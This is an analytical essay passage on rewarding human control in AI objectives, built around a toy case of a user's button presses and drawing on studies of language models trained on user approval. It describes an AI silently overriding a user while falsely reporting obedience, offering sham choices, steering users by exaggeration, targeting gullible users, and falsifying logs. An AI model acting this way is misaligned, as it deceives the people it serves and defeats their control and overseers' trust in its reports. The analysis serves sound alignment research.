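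Everitt and colleagues also define a "response incentive", which exists when every optimal policy responds to a certain variable. They suggest that designers may want an AI to have one for its shutdown button. But an AI can respond to a button without doing what the button is for. If Ana's AI has to name the button she pressed in its report, its behaviour changes with her press even under silent override. A test of whether her press affected the AI's behaviour would therefore come out positive, unless it measured execution separately.

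### Overriding, sham options and steering

Silent override relies on a false report. An AI could avoid the false report by giving Ana two buttons that both produce the option it prefers. It could then truthfully say that it had done what her button does. This sham would also score 1.5 if she believed that the buttons did different things. The experiments with social media settings and game weapons suggest that such shams sometimes satisfy people and sometimes have little effect.

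The AI could also give her real choices about things that don't matter. Suppose it adds nine unimportant decisions, obeys her on all of them, and openly overrides her on the one that affects her day. If her felt control is the average over all ten decisions, it is 0.9, and the AI scores 1.45. The AI hasn't deceived her, and she actually controls nine of the ten decisions. Even an autonomy term based on actual control would reward this policy if it only counted the decisions she controlled.

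The AI could also influence which button Ana presses and then obey her. If it always gets her to press the better one, she has a good day and feels in control, and pressing the other button would have led to a different result. The AI scores 1.5 whether the term rewards felt control or actual control. Rewarding actual control therefore removes the advantage of silently overriding Ana, but not the advantage of steering her. Carey and Everitt's definition of human control addresses this by also ruling out inappropriate influence on the person.

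Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe how a software agent gains by changing what its user does if its reward depends on the user's actions. They divide its methods into coercion, such as making people watch an advertisement before they use a recommender system; deception, such as attracting clicks with misleading headlines; and persuasion, such as using social pressure to get people to share a story. The agent can find an effective rule of thumb by chance and keep using it, without working out the consequences of each action. A system could therefore learn to steer people without any concept of their sense of control.

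In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan used neural-network models of human choice to build opponents that pushed people towards a particular pattern of choices. The method worked in all three tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response, and making a social decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations between people and AI about public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measured the models' tendency to manipulate separately from changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour.

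An AI that knew which button was better could tell Ana, which would influence her without manipulating her. Such honest advice could greatly reduce the AI's gain from deceiving her. If she took its advice on 80 per cent of the days when her first choice was wrong, she would press the better button on 94 per cent of days, and obeying her would score 1.44. Silently overriding her would score only 0.06 more. At a weight of 0.5, override would score higher than obedience only if she knew about it on fewer than 12 per cent of days.

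But the objective does not reward honesty itself. If the AI could get her to press the better button on 99 per cent of days by exaggerating the risks of the other one, it would score higher by doing so. It would have a reason to prefer honest advice only if that advice worked at least as well, or if she might notice the exaggeration and feel less in control.

### What language models learn from approval

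Nobody seems to have trained a language model on an explicit autonomy term. The closest evidence comes from models trained to win people's approval. Approval is related to felt control but doesn't measure it, since someone may give a chatbot a thumbs up because its answer was useful, quick or flattering.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Silent override depends on this kind of false report, although the model did not override the user here, because it could not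 have made the booking.

The researchers then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Ana's AI could have a similar reason to switch methods. Steering would score 1.45 if it got her to press the better button on 95 per cent of days. Silent override scores less than that once she knows about it on more than 10 per cent of days.

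Williams and colleagues also found that a model could learn whom to manipulate. In simulated therapy conversations, they made 2 per cent of users likely to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to use cues in the users' descriptions to encourage such behaviour in these users and treat the others appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. Tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any problem in the trained models.

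An AI with a felt-control term could gain by sorting people in the same way. At a weight of 0.5, it should obey a user who would always know if it ignored her, and override one who would never know. If only two users in a hundred were that easy to fool, a check on a few randomly chosen users would probably find that the AI obeyed all of them.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they almost always justified harmful actions as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. An AI that overrode Ana would have a better justification, because its overrides really would improve her days. This could make the overrides harder for the AI's designers, and anyone reading its reasoning, to recognise as a problem.

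Williams and colleagues used simulated users in these experiments and designed their feedback to be exploitable. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real people give such feedback. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but even those are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later studied how misalignment can emerge when language models compete for audiences, again with simulated people.

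*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, gives some evidence from real users. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up. The predictions agreed well with their main measure of quality, but the developers judged them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and often did not rate early clarifying questions. The prediction models therefore favoured long answers over questions.

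Asking a clarifying question is one of the main ways a chatbot can leave a decision to its user. A system trained on these ratings could learn to ask fewer questions and make more assumptions, which would reduce people's actual control without deceiving anyone. The developers now use the predictions only as an extra score for ranking possible responses.

### Approval from people who give up control

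Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their beliefs, making value judgements for them, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Risk was higher in personal conversations, and about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

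The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation.

Ratings were lower in some cases where the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude had written for them, often to partners or relatives, and then regretted it. In one summary of these conversations, they say, "It wasn't me." These conversations received fewer positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted value judgements that were not their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average, and most showed no sign of regret.

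This pattern fits the discovery condition, because approval fell where people noticed the problem and stayed high where they didn't. But the comparison is partly circular. Sharma and colleagues often identified harmful actions and value judgements by the user's expressions of regret, so lower ratings from these users are unsurprising. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that left more of the decision to them.

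Most of these users knew who was deciding. Anthropic's summary of the research stresses that people usually gave up control voluntarily, by asking Claude what to do or write, and that Claude went along with it. That is closer to delegation than to silent override. The ratings suggest that users don't reliably rate an interaction lower when they lose control, but they can't show that people want only the feeling of control. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a real desire to defer. To respect Ana's autonomy, an AI would have to let her delegate a decision when she wanted to.

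In RLHF, companies often train chatbots with a learned preference model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them, rather than on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model would encourage disempowering responses. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invited such a response, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They then generated 32 responses to each and used the preference model to pick the best from samples of increasing size, up to all 32.

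The share of disempowering responses changed little as the preference model had more responses to choose from. It should have risen if the model favoured disempowerment, so the model seems less biased towards disempowerment than the raw ratings. But the share did not fall much either, so training a chatbot on the model would not reliably reduce disempowerment. Picking the best of 32 responses is a fairly weak form of optimization. Longer training could find responses that the chatbot would almost never produce by chance, and the experiment does not show how the preference model would score those.

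The researchers used a language model to classify responses as disempowering or not, and found it unreliable. It sometimes classified two responses with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" or referred the user back to their own values. Such a phrase might give a user some real control by prompting them to think again. But a user who was going to follow the advice anyway would only feel more in control.

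Sharma and colleagues propose preference models that explicitly reward empowerment, which would be a kind of autonomy term. If a grader like theirs supplied the reward, a chatbot could raise its score by adding the phrase without changing its advice. The researchers did not train a chatbot this way or report how often the phrase changed the verdict. Still, the example shows how a term meant to reward actual control could reward the appearance of it.

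### When the feeling survives discovery

Ratings are weak evidence of how people feel after months of using a chatbot. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used chatbots every day. They also had participants keep diaries and observed some of them in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives, which is related to felt control over a particular decision but broader.

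For many participants, this feeling mattered more than the chatbot's accuracy. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her fulfil far more of her potential.

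Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gains may be illusory. Their study recorded what people said about their lives and could not establish what the chatbots had caused. Some participants described concrete results, such as better pay, and many worried about becoming dependent on AI. People with unpredictable lives and little support perceived the largest gains. They might have had the most to gain from real help, but they might also have been the easiest to satisfy with a feeling of control. The sample was small and deliberately limited to keen users, so it can't show how common any of this is.

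The discovery condition assumes that Ana loses all her felt control when she learns the truth. Rhonda's experience raises a doubt about this, because she still felt that the chatbot made her more capable after she discovered that its reports had been false. If knowing about the override took away only half of Ana's felt control, the AI would do better to override her silently whenever w × d was below 0.6. At a weight of 0.5, this would be true even if she knew about the override every day.

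## Specifying control over final states, histories, processes and counterfactuals

If an AI's autonomy term rewards felt control, the AI can gain by deceiving Ana, sometimes even after she finds out. The term therefore has to reward actual control, which its designer has to define within the objective. Control concerns the history and process that led to a result, so the definition can't refer only to ordinary final states. But even a complete history of what happened may not show whether Ana had control, because that also depends on what would have happened if she had pressed the other button.

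### What a final state leaves out

Suppose L is the better option, Ana presses L, and the AI carries out L. The final state that evening is the same whether the AI followed her press or ignored it. An objective that depends only on this final state can't reward the AI for obeying her, so it works as if it had no autonomy term.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. He distinguished the culmination outcome, which is only the end result, from the comprehensive outcome, which includes the process of choosing. One of his examples is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. Unlike Ana, she would rather someone else chose, but neither preference makes sense if it can only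 be about the culmination outcome.

Standard consumer theory values a set of options at the value of the best one. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that this implies a person would be no worse off if she lost every option except the one she would have picked. Disconnecting Ana's button would then leave her no worse off on the days when she presses for the better option. Sen distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how much it matters to her. Even if Ana is no worse off on those days, it does not follow that she is just as free.

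Suzumura and Xu (2000), in *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*, define preferences over pairs (x, A), where x is the option a person chooses and A is the menu she chooses it from. She values choice for its own sake if, for at least one x and A, she prefers choosing x from A to getting x when nothing else is available. On a day when Ana presses L and gets it, obeying gives her (L, {L, R}) and overriding gives her (L, {L}). She gets L either way, but the pairs differ, so an objective defined over pairs can favour obeying.

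Suzumura and Xu describe four types of people. An extreme consequentialist ignores the menu, and an extreme non-consequentialist cares only about how many options it has. A strong consequentialist compares results first and uses the number of options to break ties, while a strong non-consequentialist does the reverse. Ignoring the menu means giving the autonomy term a weight of 0, and comparing menus first means giving it a weight so large that no improvement in results could justify an override. Ana fits none of these types, because at a weight of 0.5 she would give up 0.3 a day for control, but not 3.

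Two axioms make the number of options the only thing that matters about a menu here. The first requires that adding the same new option to two menus never changes which pair of chosen option and menu is better. The second requires that if a menu contains only the chosen option and one alternative, it makes no difference what the alternative is. Choosing L over R is then no better than choosing L over something Ana would never want, so an AI could satisfy this measure with worthless alternatives. Suzumura and Xu accept that both axioms are open to dispute, and repeat Sen's example of someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance also offers heroin and cocaine, because the larger menu reveals what kind of person the acquaintance is.

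Ana's buttons also don't show which options are on her menu. If both buttons produce L, she has only one option. R is on her menu only if pressing R would have produced R. The pair (L, {L, R}), which gives her result and her options, therefore includes a claim about what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

### Success and decisiveness

A designer could try to avoid such claims by scoring the AI on a record of which button Ana pressed, which option the AI carried out, and how the day went. This record shows whether she had success, meaning that the result matched her choice, whatever the reason. It does not show whether she had decisiveness, meaning that a different choice would have led to a different result.

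On the 70 per cent of days when Ana presses the better option, obeying and silent override leave the same record. If the autonomy term rewards success, the AI gets credit for all of these days even if it ignores her, so silent override scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35 and obeying scores 1.2. If the term rewards decisiveness instead, silent override scores 1.0 and obeying still scores 1.2.

Obeying scores higher than silent override on both measures, but by different amounts. By overriding Ana, the AI loses 0.15 under a success term or 0.5 under a decisiveness term, and gains 0.3 in better outcomes. A success term would protect her choice only if its weight were above 1, while a decisiveness term would need a weight above 0.3. Freixas and Pons found that success and decisiveness rank voters in the same order under "anonymous" probability distributions, which treat all voters alike. The order may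 be enough for comparing two voters, but an AI that trades control against outcomes also needs the right amounts.

The political theorist Brian Barry separated power from luck in a similar way. According to *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), he defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. The two add up to the probability of success for someone who tries. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

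Suppose that trying means Ana presses the button for the option she favours, and not trying means she presses the other one. Silent override gives her a luck of 0.7 and a decisiveness of 0, while obeying gives her a luck of 0 and a decisiveness of 1. But if not trying meant leaving both buttons alone, and an obedient AI then picked at random, obeying would give her a luck of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 0.5. Anyone measuring decisiveness therefore has to state what the person would have done instead of trying.

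Lukes and Haglund think that some writers, including Keith Dowding, explain too much by luck. Dowding built on Barry's work and called capitalists "systematically lucky" because society's structure often gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that if results keep matching someone's interests, chance cannot be the whole explanation, and unequal power may maintain the match. In Ana's case, the AI has the power. She keeps having good days because the AI keeps picking what is good for her, although it could do otherwise.

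The scores for decisiveness also assume that the AI settles on a policy before Ana presses. Suppose it instead decides each day after seeing her press. On a day when she has pressed the worse button, obeying scores 0 for the outcome plus 0.5 for her decisiveness, while overriding her scores 1, so the AI overrides her. On a day when she has pressed the better button, it obeys, but she is not decisive on that day either, because it would have overridden the other press. The AI averages 1.0, although it could have averaged 1.2 by committing to obey.

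An AI that decides afresh each day would obey Ana only if the decisiveness term had a weight above 1, the same threshold as for a success term. A designer relying on a decisiveness term must therefore either get the AI to commit to a policy or set a much higher weight.

### An override that waits for mistakes

Another possible remedy is to reward the process, so that the AI gets credit only when Ana's press actually brings about the result. Silent override would earn nothing, because it bypasses her press even when she is right. But a standby overrider lets her press trigger the option she chose, and steps in only when she presses the worse button. On seven days in ten, her press brings about the result and the AI does nothing.

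In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will make sure that Jones does it, but interferes only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done anything else.

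With a term that rewards the process, standby override scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35, compared with 1.2 for obeying and 1.0 for silent override. Silent override therefore no longer beats obeying, but standby override does. Ana is never decisive under standby override, because even on a good day, pressing the other button would have made the AI step in and produce the same result. A decisiveness term therefore gives standby override only 1.0.

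Whether Ana loses anything on her good days depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to produce the result herself, as some of Lübbecke and Schnedler's participants did, she gets that on seven days in ten, but if she wanted to be able to get the other option, she never has that ability. Frankfurt's argument does not count against this, because it is about responsibility, and he accepts that what Jones does is not up to Jones.

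According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, one common reply to Frankfurt is that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom", because Black needs some earlier sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Jones could have avoided giving it. Ana has more than a flicker, because the AI waits until she has pressed a button. But she can affect only whether the AI steps in, not which option happens. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories like Frankfurt's should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise. Ana doesn't control which option happens, whoever is right about responsibility.

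### Getting what one would have chosen

Requiring Ana to be decisive through her own presses may be too strict. Sen's *Liberty as Control* (1982) assessed the idea that liberty consists of control, and in a paper the following year he called it inadequate to see liberty only in terms of who exercises control. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) discusses two of Sen's examples. In one, doctors respect an unconscious patient's wish to avoid a treatment, although they think this makes recovery less likely. In the other, police prevent street crime, which serves the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, although the police are in control. Sen calls it indirect liberty when people get what they would have chosen without making the choice themselves.

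Suppose Ana is too ill to reach her buttons, so the AI carries out the option it knows she would have chosen. A term that rewards only the effects of her button presses gives the AI no credit for this. Yet the AI has respected her wishes in a way it would not have by using her absence to do what it thought best.

Sen's examples do not justify silent override, though. The doctors follow the patient's preference against their own judgement of what is good for her. An AI that treated Ana this way would carry out what she would have pressed, even when it was the worse option, and its average outcome would be 0.7.

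A defender of silent override could reply that Ana's real preference lies in her standards, and that her wrong presses are slips. Some of them may be, and people often want others to correct their slips. But a term that measured only whether the outcome depended on her standards would give silent override the highest score. Neri and Rommeswinkel's formal definition of freedom has the same weakness. The specification must therefore specify whether the comparison changes Ana's press, her intention or her standards.

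Pettit accepts indirect liberty but adds conditions. A person must regularly get what she prefers, and get it because she prefers it. She must also be able to get either option, depending on which she prefers. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free just by coming to prefer prison. An AI could do something similar by making Ana want whatever it was going to do anyway. If it got her to press the better button every day, it could ignore her presses and still score 1.5 under a success term, whereas a decisiveness term would give it 1.0.

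Pettit also describes virtual control, in which a person lets an arrangement run without directing it but would change it if the results stopped matching her preferences. *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the distinction between active and virtual control as additional to the one between direct and indirect freedom. Suppose Ana asks the AI to pick for her and can take the decision back at any time. Its outcome is 1, and she could still get the other option by pressing for it, so the AI scores 1.5 under a decisiveness term. Silent override may look similar, but Ana has not agreed to it, and the AI's false reports stop her from noticing when it departs from her wishes.

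Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argued that Sen had mischaracterised liberty and that his defence of the account failed. The account also poses a practical danger with an AI, because somebody has to predict what Ana would have chosen, and an AI making that prediction can favour the answer that suits its other goals. A cautious designer might therefore give credit for following a predicted choice only when Ana cannot choose for herself and has not delegated the decision.

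### Control that depends on the AI's favour

Pettit's final condition is that a person's control must not depend on someone else's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, gives his poor subjects excellent food, teachers and medical care, and lets them decide how much to use. The subjects get what they choose, but only while the ruler remains willing. Pettit connects this condition to the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people who live at another's mercy are unfree even if nobody interferes with them.

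Ana's position under an obedient AI is similar. Her press decides what happens only because the AI's objective puts enough weight on her control, given the stakes. Barry's definition of power supports this comparison. He held that a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome, and Ana, though decisive, could not overcome any opposition from the AI.

The ruler may act on a whim and an AI with a fixed objective arguably cannot, but this difference helps Ana only if the objective really is fixed and the designers know what it contains. To make her control fully independent of that objective, the designers would need something outside it, such as a connection from the button that the AI cannot intercept.

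### When the AI shapes the choice

Decisiveness also leaves out how Ana arrives at her choice. If the AI steers her to the better button by exaggerating the risks of the other one, and then obeys her, it scores 1.5. It would get the same score if it gave her honest advice and she always took it.

The table compares these policies at a weight of 0.5. The columns show what the autonomy term rewards and include an objective without that term for comparison.

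| Policy | No autonomy term | Success | Process | Decisiveness | Decisiveness without improper influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Silent override | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standby override | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steering, then obeying | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Honest advice, then obeying | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the last column separates honest advice from steering. It adds a condition on influence like Carey and Everitt's.

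Improper influence is hard to define. Honest advice and manipulation can both change which button Ana presses, so a test that rejected any influence that changed her choice would reject honest advice too. A better test might be whether she would still have pressed the button she did if she had known exactly how the AI was influencing her. Honest advice would usually pass this test, and exaggeration would usually fail. But some influence, such as an appeal to a strong habit, works even on people who understand it, so some manipulation would also pass.

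Looking for an intention to manipulate would miss an AI that had learned to manipulate people simply because it worked. Lukes and Haglund make a similar point about powerful people and institutions, which affect what others believe is in their own interests, often without any deliberate strategy.

### What a reward function can express

In reinforcement learning, designers usually give an AI its objective as a Markov reward, a number for each step that depends only on the current state and the AI's action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but Abel and colleagues proved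 that each kind includes some that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains one counterexample with two states and two actions, in which a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. Control over a button has this structure. The states are "Ana has pressed L" and "Ana has pressed R", and the AI's actions are carrying out L and carrying out R. Which option is better doesn't matter yet. The AI can obey her, reverse her presses, always carry out L, or always carry out R. Her press makes a difference only in the first two cases, and a reversed button gives her useful control once she knows how it works.

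A short calculation shows why no Markov reward can favour both of the policies that give her control. After a press of L, let a be the reward for carrying out L and b the reward for carrying out R. After a press of R, let c be the reward for carrying out L and d the reward for carrying out R. Multiply each reward by how often Ana makes that press. The policies then score

obey = a + d

reverse = b + c

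always L = a + c

always R = b + d.

The scores for obeying and reversing add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores for always L and always R. Obeying and reversing therefore cannot both score higher than the policies that ignore her.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result and shows that some other kinds of objective can express the ranking, including reward machines, whose rewards can depend on a memory of past events, and linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe whole sequences of events. The AI in that proof visits both states, so its history shows what it does in each. Ana presses only one button a day, so the day's history cannot show how the AI would have responded to the other. A longer record would help if the AI used the same policy every day, but an AI that obeyed her on ordinary days might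 still override her on an important one.

A designer can still use a Markov reward to make the AI obey. The reward could include a success term, which credits each day on which the AI carries out Ana's press. But a success term makes different trade-offs from a decisiveness term. Suppose the better option is worth s and Ana errs on a share e of days. An AI that commits to a policy in advance obeys her under a decisiveness term if e × s is less than w, and under a success term if s is less than w. At a weight of 0.5, a decisiveness term protects her choice at stakes up to 5 if she errs one time in ten, but only up to 1 if she errs half the time. A success term has the same limit in both cases, so no single weight on success can reproduce the trade-offs of decisiveness.

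Using several rewards at once can help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, some combination of Markov rewards characterises that set. For example, if Ana presses each button equally often, a designer could require the AI to carry out L on at least half of days and R on at least half. This would rule out always carrying out L or always carrying out R, but would allow both obeying Ana and reversing her choices. It would also allow an AI that ignored her and tossed a coin, which would meet both requirements on average, and silent override, if each option were better on half of days. To rule out silent override, the designer would have to specify the requirements separately for days when L is better and days when R is better, and would still need another way to rule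 out the coin.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied what they call modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to get back to where it started. They worked out when a single Markov reward can express such a task, and found that it cannot express most modal tasks, or most tasks with several objectives or particular attitudes to risk. These limits apply to standard reward functions, not to every possible AI, and Skalse and Abate outline special algorithms for some of these problems.

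Decisiveness is modal in this broad sense because it depends on what would have followed a press that Ana did not make. That outcome depends on the AI's own policy, which training changes. The robot's rule may avoid this difficulty, because whether the robot can get back depends on its surroundings, which a designer may be able to map in advance.

### Whether a larger state would be enough

These results depend on what counts as a state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space as the environment. If each state includes a record of everything that has happened, any preference over histories can be expressed as a preference over final states. "L happened after Ana pressed L" is then a fact about the final state, so a success term can be defined on final states alone. Sen's comprehensive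 outcomes and Suzumura and Xu's pairs also add more to the description of the outcome.

The objection is correct, so the claim that a preference for control cannot be about final states is true only if states leave out the past. Including the past can greatly increase the number of possible states. Ana can press either of two buttons and the AI can carry out either of two options, so each day has four possible records and ten days have more than a million possible histories. Including the past is still possible, though, and a designer may not need to keep the full history.

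Even a final state that includes a record of the past may not determine what would have happened if Ana had pressed the other button. On a day when she presses the better button, obeying and standby override can leave identical records of everything outside the AI. They differ in the final state only if it also includes the AI's policy, or enough about how the AI works to determine its response to the other press. With that included, even decisiveness can be a property of the final state.

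The state must also contain what really happened, which may differ from what a log records. If the objective depends on a log that the AI can alter, the AI can raise its score by falsifying the log, just as it can by giving Ana a false report.

### Histories of experience

A preference over histories can also be entirely about experience. Ana might want to feel in control every day of her life and not care whether she is. Her preference would be about the whole history and not just how it ended, but an AI could satisfy it while silently overriding her. In the table, each kind of preference has one version about what the AI does and another about what Ana experiences.

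| What the preference ranges over | What the AI does | What Ana experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The better option has happened | Ana believes that she decided |
| History | The AI carried out her press every day | She felt in control every day |
| Process | Her press brought about the result | She felt that her press brought about the result |
| Counterfactual | If she had pressed the other button, the other option would have happened | If she had pressed the other button, she would have believed that the other option happened |

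Silent override meets every condition in the right-hand column, including the counterfactual one. The AI always tells Ana that it carried out her press, so if she had pressed the other button, she would have believed that she got the other option. A term that rewarded this dependence of her belief on her press would give silent override 1.5, the same score it would get from a term that rewarded felt control directly.

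A designer who defines control by counterfactuals instead of final states therefore still has to specify that the difference must appear in the option the AI carries out, not in its report or in Ana's beliefs.

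## Measuring actual control and training for it

Developers can train an AI to give people actual control only if they can measure it. They need to measure decisiveness, although it leaves out how a person came to make her choice. An AI can make Ana feel in control without leaving the decision to her: it can silently override her, give her sham options, or steer her to the button it prefers. Most measures and training methods guard against only some of these three tactics.

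### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as messages that it sends through its environment. The mutual information between action and result is the number of bits that the result reveals, on average, about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

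empowerment = maximum over p(actions) of I(actions; later sensor readings).

It therefore measures what an agent could do, whatever it actually does.

Suppose L and R are equally often the better option for Ana, and she is equally likely to press the wrong button in either case. If the AI obeys her, her press determines which option it carries out, so her influence over the option is 1 bit, the most that two buttons allow. If the AI overrides her, changing her press would not change the option, so her influence is 0 bits.

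Instrumental divergence measures how much the results of the available actions differ. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, defined it as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actions' probability distributions over results. For two actions with distributions P₁ and P₂,

divergence = H(average of P₁ and P₂) − average of H(P₁) and H(P₂),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. This equals the mutual information when the agent takes both actions equally often, so Ana again gets 1 bit from obeying and 0 from an override.

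Influence measured in bits does not rise in proportion to how often a person decides the result. If Ana's button decided the result on half of the days and the AI tossed a coin on the others, her influence would be only 0.19 bits. A weight that suits one of these measures would be wrong for the other.

Mistry and Liljeholm also tested whether people prefer high divergence. They had 24 students choose between gambling rooms with two slot machines each, then play six rounds in the chosen room for imaginary money. The machines gave out tokens of three colours. In some rooms, both machines had the same probability of giving each colour, so the divergence was zero. In others, each machine usually gave a different colour, and the divergence was 0.7 bits. Students preferred the high-divergence rooms when average payoffs were equal. In a second experiment, with another 24 students, a computer played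 in one of the two rooms by alternating between the machines. The preference for high divergence disappeared when the computer would play in the high-divergence room, which suggests that students did not simply want a variety of tokens.

Some of this preference may have been practical. The tokens' values changed every few blocks, always after students had committed to a room. Under one set of values, one machine in a high-divergence room paid an average of $2.30 a play and the other $1.60, so a student could switch to the better one. In a zero-divergence room, both machines paid $2.30 or both paid $1.60. The high-divergence room therefore gave students some protection against changes in value, and Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might shrink or vanish if values never changed. The students had also learned the machines' probabilities beforehand, so the experiment can't distinguish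 a preference for actual control from a preference for felt control.

### Why records of behaviour mislead

Ana's influence is 0 bits under silent override, but it would look higher in records of ordinary days. The AI carries out the option she pressed on 70 per cent of days, because her presses and its actions both depend on which option is better. The mutual information between them is 1 − H(0.7, 0.3), or about 0.12 bits. An AI that obeyed her but accidentally swapped the options on 30 per cent of days would leave the same record of presses and options, but with that AI her press would change the probability of getting L by 40 percentage points.

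The error grows as Ana's judgement improves. If she pressed the better button on 90 per cent of days, her measured control under silent override would be 0.53 bits, and if she were always right it would be 1 bit, the same as if the AI obeyed her. Records can also understate control. If someone pressed L on nine days in ten, their measured control would be only 0.47 bits even if the AI always obeyed, and if they always pressed L it would be 0.

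Klyubin and colleagues explain that mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show what causes what, whereas channel capacity assumes complete control over the input. To measure Ana's influence, an experimenter would have to set her presses independently of everything else that affects the result.

Where the experimenter measures the effect also matters. Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment at the agent's own sensors, and wrote that the agent's control from a "god's eye view" does not matter. This suits their purpose of finding a general drive that might guide animals and robots. But if Ana learns about results only from the AI's reports, her sensors register whatever the AI tells her.

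| Policy | Press and option, presses set at random | Press and option, ordinary days | Press and report, presses set at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Open override | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Silent override | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Steering, then obeying | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AI that maximised Ana's empowerment, as measured at her own sensors, would have no reason to prefer obeying her to silently overriding her. Measuring empowerment at the option instead, with her button presses set at random, removes the advantage of silently overriding her or of giving her two buttons that do the same thing. However, no column in the table distinguishes steering her from obeying her.

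Many AI systems would have to estimate influence from experience. An estimator that learns from people's ordinary behaviour will tend to learn the middle column, unless its data include every fact that both the person and the AI respond to. If the data recorded which option was better, the estimator could use only the days when L was better, and those days would show that the AI carried out L whatever Ana pressed. But a capable AI may respond to facts that its developers never recorded, and if Ana partly notices the same facts, the AI's overrides will look like obedience in the data.

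### Training assistants to empower people

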